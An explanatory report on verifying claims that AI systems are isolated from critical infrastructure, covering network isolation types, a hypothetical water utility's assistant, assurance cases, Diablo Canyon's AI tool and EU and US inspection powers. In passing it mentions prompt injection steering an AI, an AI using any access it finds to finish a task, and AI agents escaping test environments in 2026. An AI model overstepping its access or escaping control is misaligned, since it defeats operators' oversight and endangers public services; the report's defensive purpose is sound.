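# Verifying developers' claims that AI systems are isolated from critical infrastructure

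## What it means to say an AI system is isolated

An isolation claim is a statement that an AI system cannot reach, or cannot affect, the systems that run a critical service such as electricity or drinking water. The developer (the company that builds or supplies the AI system) or the operator (the company that runs the AI system or the plant beside it) may make the claim to a regulator. The reviewer is the regulator's inspector or independent assessor who checks the claim. In a paper review, the reviewer relies only on documents that the developer or operator supplied.

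Critical infrastructure means systems, such as power grids, water works, gas pipelines and railways, whose failure would seriously disrupt an essential service. Engineers call the computers that control physical equipment in these systems operational technology (OT). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment, or that manage devices which do. Valve controllers and electronic door locks are both examples. According to NIST, every kind of critical infrastructure uses OT.

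Operators usually run a control network for operational technology (OT) traffic and a business network for office work. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) recommends separating them, partly because the business network typically allows internet access, email and remote logins and the control network does not. Older OT had no outside connections. But companies now often want to connect the two networks, to save on installation costs or to send plant data to business software and cloud services, and using an AI system to analyse plant data is one more reason to do so. NIST began revising the guide with its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026).

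### Where an AI system can sit in a plant

The usual map of these networks is the Purdue model, a 1990s scheme that sorts a company's computers into levels by how close they are to the machinery. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate and seven partner agencies published joint guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which gives examples of AI at each Purdue level. Some of these uses are established and others are only potential.

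| Purdue level | What is there | An example of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and the motors and valves that act on the process | Sensor readings serve as training data for predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process or line | A lightweight model inside the controller flags anomalies |
| 2: local supervision | Software and screens from which staff watch and steer a process | A model looks for early signs of equipment trouble |
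| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems for the whole site, including the historian, a database of past readings | A model predicts from historian data when equipment will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate systems | A language model or AI agent (software that takes actions on its own) helps with business workflows |

The levels help a reviewer identify which boundary a claim is about. CISA and its partners place predictive models mostly at Levels 0 to 3 and large language models at Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the control network. An operator who says a Level 4 chatbot is isolated is therefore referring to whatever separates Level 4 from the levels below. The same claim about a model inside a Level 1 controller would make little sense, since that model is already part of the equipment. Some OT devices now come with built-in AI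 that may need an internet connection, so replacing a controller could give a plant both an AI system and a new outside link.

### Four meanings of "isolated"

People use "isolated" to describe at least four arrangements, which are, from strongest to weakest, an air gap, a one-way gateway, segmentation, and a rule against connecting. This ranking reflects the kind of mistake that would make the claim of isolation false, so a well-run firewall may still protect a plant better than an air gap that staff cross every day with USB sticks.

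**Air gap.** *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines an air gap by two conditions: the two systems have no physical connection, and data passes between them only by hand, under human control, as when a person carries a disk across a room. The definition doesn't mention radio. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) is a reply on a standards mailing list to a colleague who had suggested adding the words "or wirelessly". In this report an air gap means no data link of any kind, wired or wireless, because on the narrower reading an operator could arguably call a plant air-gapped while a cellular modem was running inside it.

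A single link is enough to make a claim of isolation false. A contractor might plug in a cable for an afternoon and forget to unplug it, or a supplied product might contain an unlisted communications device. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies in other countries in 2026, warns that an unsecured radio link inside an OT network may not appear on the network diagrams.

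Removable media are more awkward because the definition allows them. If an engineer carries a file that the AI system produced across the air gap and loads it into a controller, the system has affected the equipment, even though the air gap is intact and the system still cannot reach the equipment over a network. Attackers also use removable media. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which 24% of respondents named compromised removable media as an entry point, up from 15%. That category includes the USB drives and engineering laptops that carry patches into air-gapped plants.

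A **one-way gateway** connects two networks through hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. Engineers also call it a data diode or a unidirectional gateway. NIST's *unidirectional gateway* entry requires hardware that is physically unable to send any information back to the source network. If the control network is the source, plant readings can leave and nothing can return through the gateway. Operators can also make traffic one-way through network settings alone, but a wrong setting can then reopen the return direction. NCSC explains that the hardware prevents this from happening accidentally. The hardware also gives an inspector a physical object to examine.

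The claim would fail only if someone installed the one-way gateway facing the wrong way or left a second connection that bypassed it. It is worth asking which way a data diode faces, since not every diode faces outward. NCSC suggests using diodes to bring hard-to-inspect data into isolated networks, such as logs into a monitoring environment. A diode facing into the control network would let an AI system's messages in and block only the replies, and some commands need no reply. A developer could therefore be right that there is a data diode between the AI system and the control network, and that fact could still fail to support the claim.

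**Segmentation.** The two systems share a physical network, and device settings keep them apart. The device is usually a firewall, which passes or blocks traffic according to a list of rules. Stouffer and colleagues call appropriate configuration essential and advise rules that allow connections only between adjacent Purdue levels, so that a Level 4 office computer cannot connect directly to equipment at Level 2 or below.

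Much more can go wrong here. A single mistaken rule could break the isolation, as could a rule loosened for maintenance and never restored, a stolen administrator password, or an unpatched flaw in the firewall. The claim can also be false while every rule works as intended. Suppose Level 4 can connect to Level 3, and Level 3 to Level 2, as adjacent-level rules permit. An AI system at Level 4 then has no direct connection to Level 2, but it may be able to reach it through any Level 3 machine it can control. "No direct connection" is a much weaker claim than "cannot reach", though a hurried reader can easily confuse them. Security agencies no longer rely on the boundary alone. The US National Security Agency (NSA) published "zero trust" guidance for OT in 2026, which ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* summarises. Zero trust means assuming that intruders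 may already be inside the network and continuously verifying every user, device and communication.

**A rule not to connect** can be a company policy, a contract clause, or an instruction in the AI system's configuration. The path exists, but somebody has forbidden its use. An AI system that has a working login for a plant system and an instruction not to use it belongs in this category. The claim of isolation becomes false the first time a person or the AI system breaks the rule, even if no equipment fails. An employee may break it in a hurry. The AI system may misread the instruction, or follow hostile text that an attacker has planted in its input (prompt injection, which CISA and its partners list among the risks specific to AI). AI agents also got out of developers' test environments in 2026. Such a rule is evidence of the operator's intent, but it is hard to see how it could support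 a claim that the AI system "cannot" reach critical infrastructure.

### What the 2025 joint guidance recommends

CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the operational technology (OT) side pushes data out to the AI system and the AI system has no persistent access back in. They don't ask operators to air-gap every AI system. Where plant data has to cross to the business network, they recommend one-way transfer and audited staging buffers, meaning intermediate storage whose contents someone can check. The stated purpose is to keep the AI system from becoming a lasting attack path into OT. The NSA (2025) included the same advice among the main points of its announcement, with the qualifier "where appropriate".

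NCSC wants every connection to start from inside the OT network, which removes open ports that an outsider could try to connect to. But many firewalls track connections, and once a machine inside has opened one, they let the replies back in without a separate rule. An operator can therefore follow the advice to push data out and still have an AI system whose answers come back into the plant. A reviewer who is told that all connections are outbound can't conclude that data moves only one way, as it would through a one-way gateway.

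CISA and its partners recommend limiting AI's active control of OT unless a human is in the loop, citing safety and delays in response. They say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They also want a failsafe that returns any AI-run process to conventional automation or manual operation. Where an AI system does send setpoints (target values for things like temperature or pressure), Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS survey report, recommends rejecting values outside the equipment's limits and capping how fast they can change, according to Help Net Security. These measures make an AI system's influence safer, but they don't isolate the system. If an operator approves the pump speed an AI system recommends, the system still affects the pump through the operator.

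The guidance is voluntary, so an operator may cite it without having adopted any of it. Newer US documents may also use different terms. According to ExecutiveGov, an executive order of 29 September 2026 tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" for the same technologies.

### Why the claim usually arrives on paper

Secrecy is one fair reason for operators to withhold evidence of isolation. The documents that would best support an isolation claim are network diagrams, equipment inventories and control logic. CISA and its partners single out this kind of material for protection because it is highly valuable to attackers and remains so for years. Sending a full network diagram to an outside reviewer creates another copy that could be stolen. Many operators would rather send a summary or a signed statement, even where the law requires them to keep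 the underlying records.

There are also few inspectors, and the sites are scattered. A water company may have pumping stations across a whole region, and each visit requires someone who understands both the machinery and the network. That person could read many more files in the same week. Inspectors also have no ready-made test because, according to the agencies, current international standards for AI are written broadly with office IT in mind.

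The third reason is that the party making the claim often lacks the information to support it. A developer knows what its product is designed to connect to, but it generally can't see the customer's firewall rules or the laptop that an engineer carries between the two networks. The customer can see those but may not be able to see inside the product. CISA and its partners warn that a lack of transparency from vendors could hide functions that make external connections or change standard engineering workflows. They advise operators to require vendors to disclose AI features in their contracts, and to ask whether the product can run on site without continuous access to the internet or the vendor's cloud. They accept proof that the vendor has done its own security audits of the AI system, so the operator's evidence may depend on the vendor's audits.

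In the SANS survey, 37% of responding organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for OT automation, production optimisation or process control. Of the AI deployments already in operation, 26% could send data or commands into the control systems, mostly through the cloud, and for another 26% the organisation did not know whether this was possible. These answers are self-reported, and respondents who were sure may also have been wrong, so the true share with write access may well be higher than 26%. Such a system typically combines an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor's equipment, and Help Net Security reports that the survey found no single one of those parties documents whether the combination can send commands into the plant.

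## Turning the claim into statements that can be tested

A hypothetical water utility serves 300,000 customers. Staff in one control room monitor its pumps, valves, tanks and treatment equipment at 120 locations. The utility has bought an AI maintenance assistant, built around a language model, and runs it on a server in the business network. Every hour, the historian, which stores sensor readings in the control network, copies them to a database on the business network. The assistant checks this copy for signs of wear and drafts work orders such as "replace the bearing on pump 3". A maintenance planner approves or rejects each draft, and technicians carry out the approved ones.

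The regulator asks whether the assistant could interfere with the water supply. The utility answers, "The AI system is isolated from our operational systems", and attaches a network diagram, a list of firewall rules and a letter in which the vendor states that it did not design the assistant to connect to control equipment.

The utility's one-line claim is hard to disprove because it doesn't define "the AI system" or "isolated." If an inspector finds that the assistant can take over the database server, and that this server can open a connection into the control network, the utility could honestly reply that "the AI system" meant only the model. If a technician damages a pump by following a bad work order, the utility could honestly reply that "isolated" referred to networks.

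The reviewer should rewrite the claim as specific statements before weighing any evidence, and get the utility to agree to the new wording. A statement is specific enough when the reviewer can name in advance an observation that would prove it false.

### What each statement has to name

The statement should identify the AI system by its model and version, the host (the machine it runs on), the tools (functions that let the model do things, such as query a database) and the accounts it logs in with. A language model by itself only produces text, so its reach depends mostly on the tools and accounts. A product name is not enough, because a vendor's update can add a tool that greatly extends the system's reach without changing the name.

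**The protected system.** "Our operational systems" could mean only the controllers beside the pumps. At the invented utility, it should also include the control-room computers, the historian and the laptops that engineers use to program controllers. The historian is easy to leave out because it doesn't control any equipment, but altered readings in it could lead staff to make a bad decision about a pump even if nobody had touched the controller.

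A utility that says an AI system is isolated from its infrastructure could mean that no cable connects the two, that no network connection exists, or that the system has no influence on the infrastructure at all. An operator can use "isolated" for anything from an air gap to a rule against connecting, and different evidence would refute each meaning.

A testable claim of isolation states the period it covers. An inspector who finds no cable connecting the two networks has evidence only about the day of the inspection. If a contractor connected the networks for one afternoon in August, the claim "isolated since installation" is false, even if "isolated on the day of the inspection" is true.

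A testable claim specifies whom or what the isolation must stop: someone making a mistake, an outsider breaking in, an insider with legitimate access, or the AI system acting by itself. A locked cabinet may be enough to prevent accidents but not to stop an employee who has the key. A password in a forgotten text file matters little if the only worry is a careless technician, but it matters a lot if the AI system can read the file. The system may use whatever access it finds to finish a task, even if it isn't hostile.

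An outsider can also act through the AI system by steering the assistant with prompt injection. Statements about what the assistant can reach should therefore hold no matter who is steering it.

An operator can reasonably decline to promise protection against all four. For example, the invented utility can't easily promise that its own firewall administrator couldn't open the firewall. Saying so is better than letting the regulator assume otherwise.

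### A checklist of paths

A reviewer can't test "every path" as a single item, but can work through the kinds of path one at a time.

| Path | Where to look | Evidence that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | Links between the business and control networks, including temporary ones | For an air gap, any connecting cable. For segmentation, a connection that gets from the AI system to the control network |
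| Radio | Wi-Fi, cellular modems and telemetry radios, especially at remote locations | A working radio device that joins control equipment to a network the AI system can use |
| Vendor remote support | The connections that suppliers use to maintain the AI system or the controllers | A support connection through which the AI system can get to control equipment |
| Shared services | Login servers, backups and other services that both networks use | A service that the AI system can change and the control system relies on |
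| Accounts | Logins that the AI system holds, and passwords in files it can read | A login available to the AI system that a control-network machine accepts |
| Removable media | USB drives and engineering laptops | A file from the AI system on a drive or laptop that staff connected to control equipment |
| Software updates | New versions of the AI product and of the controllers' software | An update that gave the AI system a new tool or connection into the plant, or controller code that the AI system wrote |
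| People acting on the output | Planners, technicians and control-room staff | A change to equipment that someone made because of the AI system's output |

Shared services are probably the easiest to miss. Suppose both of the invented utility's networks check passwords against the same login server. The firewall rules have to permit that traffic, so someone reading them would see nothing wrong. But whoever controls the login server decides who can log in on both sides of the firewall.

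Two links that each look harmless can together form a route to critical infrastructure, as with the database server, so the statements need to cover routes through other machines as well as direct ones.

The last row of the table is a problem for the utility because the utility bought the assistant to influence maintenance. The assistant affects equipment through the people who act on its drafts, so the claim that it "cannot affect" equipment was false from the first approved work order. The utility can reasonably claim instead that a competent person checks each draft before anyone acts on it. The approval log could show that this is false, for example if a planner approved forty drafts in two minutes, which is too fast to have checked them.

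An AI system can also affect infrastructure by failing to report a problem. If technicians stop making their own rounds because the assistant usually spots worn parts, a pump may fail when the assistant misses one. This can happen even if the assistant has no connection or login to the pump, and an isolation claim wouldn't normally cover it, but the regulator ought to know that staff depend on the tool in this way.

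### The invented utility's claim, rewritten

The rewritten claim first defines its terms. "The assistant" means the installed version of the model, its server, its database-query and work-order tools, and its one account. "The control system" means the controllers at all 120 locations, the control-room computers, the historian, the engineering laptops and the network that joins them. The claim covers the period from 1 June 2026, when the utility installed the assistant, to 30 November 2026. The statements must hold against accidents, outsiders and the assistant acting by itself. The utility makes no claim about a malicious insider.

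1. **Network.** The assistant could not send data to the control system, by cable or radio, either directly or through another machine. One successful connection, in the logs or in a test, refutes this.
2. **Copied readings.** The assistant could read the copied sensor readings but could not change them or the server that holds them. One successful change made with the assistant's account refutes this.
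3. **Accounts and shared services.** No login that the assistant held or could read worked on the control system, and the assistant could not change any service that the control system relies on. A single working login would be enough to refute it.
4. **Vendor access and updates.** No support connection or software update gave the assistant a route to the control system. An update record that lists a new plant connection refutes this.
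5. **Files.** Nobody loaded a file that the assistant had produced into control equipment. Such a file on a controller or an engineering laptop refutes this.
6. **People.** A planner checked every work order from the assistant before a technician acted on it. A completed order with no approval, or with an approval that came too fast for anyone to have read it, refutes this.

The utility may not want to sign all six statements. It might realise that it doesn't know what is on the engineering laptops and withdraw the statement on files. That would be useful, because the regulator would have learned something that had not been clear from the original claim, before anyone visited a pumping station.

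The document pack covers little of this list. The network diagram and firewall rules help test the network statement and, to a lesser extent, the one about copied readings. The vendor's letter helps test part of the statement about vendor access. The pack has nothing on accounts, files or people. Without a change history, the diagram and firewall rules each show the setup on only one date in the six-month period.

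### Joining the evidence to the claim

Engineers have a standard way to set this out, called an assurance case. Its three basic parts are a claim about a system, evidence for the claim, and an argument explaining why the evidence supports it. An assurance case about safety is a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, traces their formal introduction to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. Their use has since spread to healthcare and high-rise building safety. Among the international standards for assurance cases in general, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025) defines the vocabulary, and ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022) gives the structure, including a separate element for context, where the utility's definitions and dates would naturally go.

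The argument is the part that a paper review tends to skip. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the reasoning that shows why the claim holds, for instance by breaking it into smaller claims. For the invented utility's network statement, the parts might look like this:

- Claim: the assistant could not send data to the control system between June and November.
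- Evidence: the firewall's rule list contains no rule that lets the assistant's server connect to the control network.
- Argument: all traffic between the two networks goes through this firewall, the firewall does what its list specifies, the same list was in force for the whole period, and the assistant could not use any other machine that the rules do let through.

Written out like this, the argument rests on four assumptions, and the rule list by itself establishes none of them. The vendor's letter is even weaker support, because getting from "we did not design it to connect" to "it cannot connect" requires assuming that software never does anything its makers didn't intend, which few engineers would accept.

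A developer may also switch from claiming isolation to making an inability argument, which holds that the model lacks the skill to cause the harm, without making the switch obvious. Safety cases for advanced AI often use inability arguments, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* discusses a published template for "cyber inability". If the vendor told the regulator that its assistant wouldn't know how to operate a pump, that would be an inability argument and would not support a claim about isolation. The next model upgrade could also make that argument false, but it would not add a physical connection to the pump.

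Assurance specialists call anything that would undermine a claim, or the step from the evidence to the claim, a defeater. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a written record for each one. The record gives the reason for raising the defeater, the assumptions behind it and how much damage it would do to the argument. One of the paper's examples of such a reason is a mismatch between the scope of the evidence and the claim, which is the usual trouble with isolation claims. A card for the invented utility might read:

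- Defeater: a cellular modem at one of the 120 locations bypasses the firewall.
- Reason for raising it: the rule list covers only traffic that goes through the firewall.
- Assumption to check: the network diagram includes every outside link.
- Impact: the network statement fails if the assistant's server can get to the modem. The damage may extend beyond that location, since all 120 share a control network.

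The utility might dismiss this card by saying "we don't use modems". *Defeater Cards* calls for a recorded justification when someone dismisses a defeater, so that a reviewer can audit the reasoning. Here the reviewer would ask how the utility knows it has no modems. A purchasing record and a recent site survey would be a decent answer, but "the diagram doesn't have any" would be circular.

A fair complaint about this process is that it produces paperwork. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* acknowledges that safety cases can become lengthy, and *Defeater Cards* warns that superficial arguments and manipulated confidence figures can create an illusion of rigour. The invented utility could hire a consultant to turn its three documents into a forty-page assurance case without telling the regulator anything new about the network. For a claim this size, the six statements and a page or two of defeaters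 are probably enough.

### Diablo Canyon

Diablo Canyon is California's only operating nuclear power plant. Its owner, the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), uses an AI tool there called Neutron Enterprise, made by the startup Atomic Canyon, to search technical records. Both companies have publicly described the tool's setup, so the method can be tried on their statements. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that Neutron has a route to the reactor controls.

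The accounts agree that the tool runs at the plant. In PG&E's *Nuclear*, a company event transcript, Atomic Canyon's chief executive Trey Lauderdale says the AI chips are "on premise" and that "no data leaves". The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* reports eight Nvidia H100 chips. Lauderdale and Maureen Zawalick, a PG&E vice president, both told its reporter that the installation had no cloud access, so that sensitive documents would stay on site. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, whose supercomputer Atomic Canyon used to train the models, says Neutron Enterprise runs behind a company's firewall. The version matters because Atomic Canyon's *AI-powered innovation* also advertises a free Neutron hosted on Atomic Canyon's own cloud.

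"No data leaves" is a claim about confidentiality, while an isolation claim concerns what the AI system can reach. A server could keep every document on site and still have a network route to plant equipment. "No cloud access" is also narrower than it sounds, since a machine can have an internet connection without using a cloud service. Oak Ridge National Laboratory reports that Atomic Canyon plans further versions of its models. If PG&E adopts them, it will need a way to bring them into the plant, so software updates are an obvious path to ask about.

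The accounts are less consistent on what the tool connects to and when it went into service. In November 2024, World Nuclear News' *AI solution deployed at Diablo Canyon* (2024) described it as already in use and reported PG&E's statement that it would integrate with the plant's "existing systems". Utility Dive's report on the same announcement gave a start date of early 2025. The Markup reported that in spring 2025 the first users were searching only public regulatory documents, and that PG&E hoped to add the plant's internal documents in the third quarter. A PG&E representative said in KCBX's *PG&E reports on Diablo Canyon’s future to an independent safety committee* (2026) that regular use began in August 2025.

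Descriptions of the connections range from narrow to very broad. Nuclear Engineering International writes that Neutron scans "the plant's private servers". A slide hosted by EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, describes search "across all data sources" and support for operational tasks. In World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, Atomic Canyon lists a station's licensing basis, procedures, maintenance history and engineering records, but it is describing the product in general and may not mean Diablo Canyon's installation. These are most likely loose descriptions of the same document databases. Taken literally, though, "all data sources" would include live plant data, so a reviewer should ask for the actual list of sources.

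Both companies present the tool as an aid to people. Zawalick calls it a copilot and says it isn't a decision-maker, and Lauderdale told The Markup that he didn't want AI running the plant "right now". But the intended role is growing. Zawalick told Utility Dive that the tool could eventually help with maintenance and operations, and the director of the project at the plant told Oak Ridge National Laboratory that the next step was to apply it to work such as developing procedures. Staff follow procedures when they work on equipment, so a tool that helps write procedures has more influence on the plant than one that finds old reports, even if its network connections stay the same.

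Oversight has been fairly light, judging by public accounts. Lauderdale told The Markup that his company briefs the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission voluntarily and has no official relationship with it. Zawalick had met the commission's AI working group around December 2024 but had held no further discussions on AI regulation when the article came out.

The state has its own watchdog, the Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee. CPUC, California's utilities regulator, describes it as a three-member body that visits the plant, holds public meetings and makes findings and recommendations. The committee's lawyer told The Markup that it first heard of the Neutron deal through the media. A committee representative then made fact-finding visits in December 2024 and January 2025, and the committee concluded that it had no safety concerns at that time. AI at the plant was on its agenda again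 in October 2025, according to *The Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee meets locally* (2025) by Mothers for Peace, a local group that opposes the plant. In December 2025 PG&E demonstrated the tool to Richard McWhorter, a consultant to the committee. KCBX reported that McWhorter relayed PG&E's emphasis on keeping a human as the decision-maker, saw no significant safety concerns, and advised the committee to review the plant's AI plans frequently.

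The reports of these visits describe meetings with PG&E staff and a demonstration. A demonstration is good evidence of how the tool behaves when used as intended, but weak evidence of which machines its server can connect to.

A reviewer could ask PG&E to support two statements. First, since August 2025, the server that runs Neutron Enterprise has had no connection, either directly or through the record systems it searches, to any network that carries reactor-control traffic. PG&E may well be able to show this easily, and a single such connection would refute it. Second, nobody has changed a procedure or an equipment setting based on a Neutron summary without opening the underlying document. The Markup notes that the summaries could contain errors even though the tool doesn't alter the documents. A maintenance record that relied on a summary alone would refute the second statement, but PG&E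 would need to keep detailed enough records for someone to find it.

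## Who may look behind the documents

PG&E would not have to support either statement just because a reviewer asked. A reviewer who wants more than the operator offers needs a right to it under a law, a licence or a contract. In the European Union (EU), the AI-specific law relies mostly on a file that the developer writes about its own product, while older laws on product safety and network security let officials enter a site and run tests. In the United States, reviewers' rights depend on the industry.

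### The developer's file under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts its main duties on "high-risk" AI systems. The developer of such a system must manage its risks, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. A list called Annex III sets out high-risk uses. Point 2 of the list covers AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. (In the Act's vocabulary the developer is the "provider" and the operator is the "deployer".)

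Article 6(3) lets a developer exempt a system that is on the list. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the latest changes marked, gives four conditions, and meeting one is enough. The developer must intend the system to:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into folders
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
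- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a finished human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- do preparatory work for an assessment

A system that profiles individual people can never use the exemption. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats the four conditions as exhaustive, with no separate assessment of how much risk remains. A developer therefore can't claim the exemption just because its product is air-gapped.

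Article 6(4) requires a developer that uses the exemption to document its reasoning before selling the system and to show the file to national authorities on request. According to the European Commission, the file should describe the system's intended purpose, why it would otherwise count as high-risk, which condition for the exemption applies and why, and why the system does not profile people. None of this is evidence about a network, since a developer could complete all four parts honestly without knowing whether its customer has a firewall.

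The developer must also register the exempted system in an EU database, where the Commission encourages buyers to look it up. High-risk systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead.

Article 80 requires a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products on sale, to evaluate a developer's claim that a system is not high-risk if it has sufficient reason to think the claim is wrong. It can then order the developer to comply, and it can fine a developer that misclassified the system to get around the rules. But it evaluates the classification against the four conditions and the Commission's guidelines, so it could overturn the exemption without learning whether the system can reach a pump.

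### How the draft guidelines treat isolation

The Commission's draft, published in May 2026, bases classification on what the developer intends the system to do, judged from the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. To count as high-risk in critical infrastructure, a system must also have a safety function, meaning that it directly protects the infrastructure against failures that could injure people or damage property. Human approval of the output does not change the classification, because the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

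Neither test includes network reach. The European Commission gives an AI pressure sensor in a water system as an example of high-risk AI, although a device that only reports pressure can't open a valve. The Commission excludes a tool that forecasts electricity demand to optimise the grid, because other systems handle the core safety functions. So a completely isolated system can be high-risk, while one with a live connection to the plant might not be.

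A few examples do mention separation. The Commission leaves out a gas-pipeline maintenance tool partly because the existing safety systems keep working independently of it. It also leaves out a cybersecurity monitor for energy networks, which it describes as operating independently from the OT that controls the grid. It also wants developers to consider whether a backup system would prevent the harm. A developer could reasonably cite isolation to support such statements, but the examples include no test for whether the independence is real.

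Suppose the invented water utility is in the EU. Its assistant looks for worn parts, and the Commission's list of safety functions includes detecting worn parts where skipped maintenance could directly lead to physical harm. That points towards a high-risk classification. But the Commission also leaves out two predictive-maintenance tools, one for roads and one for gas pipelines, because other safeguards would still work without them. The utility's classification therefore probably depends on whether it has other safeguards if the assistant misses a failing pump, such as an alarm, a standby pump or technicians who still make their own rounds, and the vendor is unlikely to know that.

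A vendor that decides its assistant is a safety component will find the exemption hard to use. The closest condition covers preparatory work, but the Commission excludes systems that produce a specific recommendation, and "replace the bearing on pump 3" is clearly one. If the vendor decides the assistant is not a safety component, the product is not on the Annex III list, so Article 6(4) doesn't apply and the vendor doesn't have to do a self-assessment or register.

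The Commission would assess linked AI agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so developers couldn't avoid the rules by splitting a product into harmless-looking parts. This would close a gap like the one in the invented utility's original claim, where "the AI system" could have meant only the model.

The European Commission also reads the critical-infrastructure category narrowly, as covering only operators that a member state has designated as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, a 2022 law on keeping essential services running. The same assistant could therefore be high-risk at one water company and not at another. A designated operator doesn't have to tell its suppliers about its status, so the company responsible for the self-assessment may not know whether it has to write one. The Commission suggests that suppliers may meet the high-risk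 requirements voluntarily, or that operators can demand this in their contracts without giving the reason. AI safety components in nuclear energy production fall outside the category, although those in a nuclear plant's ordinary electrical parts could be inside it.

The guidelines are still a draft. A consultation closed in July, but the Commission had not adopted a final version as of 20 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance-software vendor, says the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year. Law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities are expected to follow the guidelines.

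### What the July 2026 amendments changed

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its main effect was to postpone duties under the Act. Those for Annex III systems were due to apply from August 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) still gave that date on 3 December 2026.

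The amending regulation gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026. The Commission's guidelines, due on 2 February 2026, were also late, and IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* says that this delay played a key role in speeding the amendments through.

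Article 6 is among the postponed provisions, so nobody has to write a self-assessment before December 2027, and some developers may never have to. Legal 500 explains that the Act's high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market or in service before that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The invented utility installed its assistant in June 2026, so if the utility is private and the vendor makes only minor updates, the assistant may stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely.

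The amendment left the exemption unchanged. Its four conditions and the duty to document read the same in the earlier text, which the European Commission's *Article 6* reproduces. Lawmakers did clarify what counts as a safety component. AI used only for purposes like convenience or efficiency, with no bearing on safety, does not count, while AI whose failure would endanger health and safety does. The second rule fits poorly with the draft guidelines, which exclude a tool for forecasting grid imbalances even though the Commission accepts that its errors could affect grid stability. The final guidelines may have to reclassify some of these examples.

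The amendments also gave new powers to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI. It now has exclusive authority over most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and can inspect company premises, though it needs a judge's permission where national law requires it. National authorities still supervise the critical-infrastructure systems in Annex III. The AI Office's exclusive authority covers an operator only if the operator, or another company in the same group, made the AI system, so it would not extend to a water company that bought one.

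### Powers to enter a site and test

National authorities can go further than the self-assessment because the AI Act gives them the inspection powers in the Market Surveillance Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020. Article 14 of that regulation lets officials demand technical documents, inspect without notice, enter a company's business premises, and take samples and reverse-engineer them. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, everyone with duties under the Act is subject to these powers, including those who only use an AI system at work. So on paper, an official could enter a water company's control room because of an AI product.

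The official would still need an AI Act question to investigate, and the Act has no rule that an AI system must be isolated. The closest is a cybersecurity requirement for high-risk systems, which also does not apply until December 2027. Under Article 74, officials can see source code only if they need it to judge compliance, and only after checks based on the developer's data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. This limit hardly matters for an isolation claim, since source code reveals little about a customer's network. An authority that cannot get information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office to enforce access, and the AI Office must reply within 30 days.

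NIS2, the EU's 2022 directive on network security, is much better suited to checking an isolation claim. It regulates an operator's networks whether or not the operator uses AI, so nobody first has to decide whether the AI is high-risk. Member states apply the directive through national laws, so details vary. A drinking-water company with 250 or more staff generally counts as an "essential" entity, as does any operator that a member state has designated as critical. Medium-sized water companies are usually "important" entities, and the authorities have weaker powers over them.

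| Power | Essential entities (Article 32) | Important entities (Article 33) |
|---|---|---|
| When the authority may act | At any time, including random checks | After evidence or signs of a breach |
| On-site inspections | Yes | Yes, once there are grounds |
| Security audits | Regular, targeted and ad hoc | Targeted only |
| Security scans | Yes | Yes |
| Proof that policies are in force | Audit results and the evidence behind them | Audit results and the evidence behind them |

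An authority that receives a policy on segmentation can ask for the audit of the firewall that enforces it. The operator normally pays for a targeted audit by an outside body.

In the United States, Congress made reliability standards for the high-voltage grid mandatory in 2005, under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards and, with its regional bodies, audits grid companies against them. FERC also conducts some audits. One of the security standards, CIP-010, requires operators to assess their more important control systems for vulnerabilities at least every 15 months. This assessment may be "paper or active", but for the highest-impact systems operators must also do an active one at least every 36 months, where technically feasible. These standards mostly apply only to the high-voltage grid, so they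 may not cover a local distribution company.

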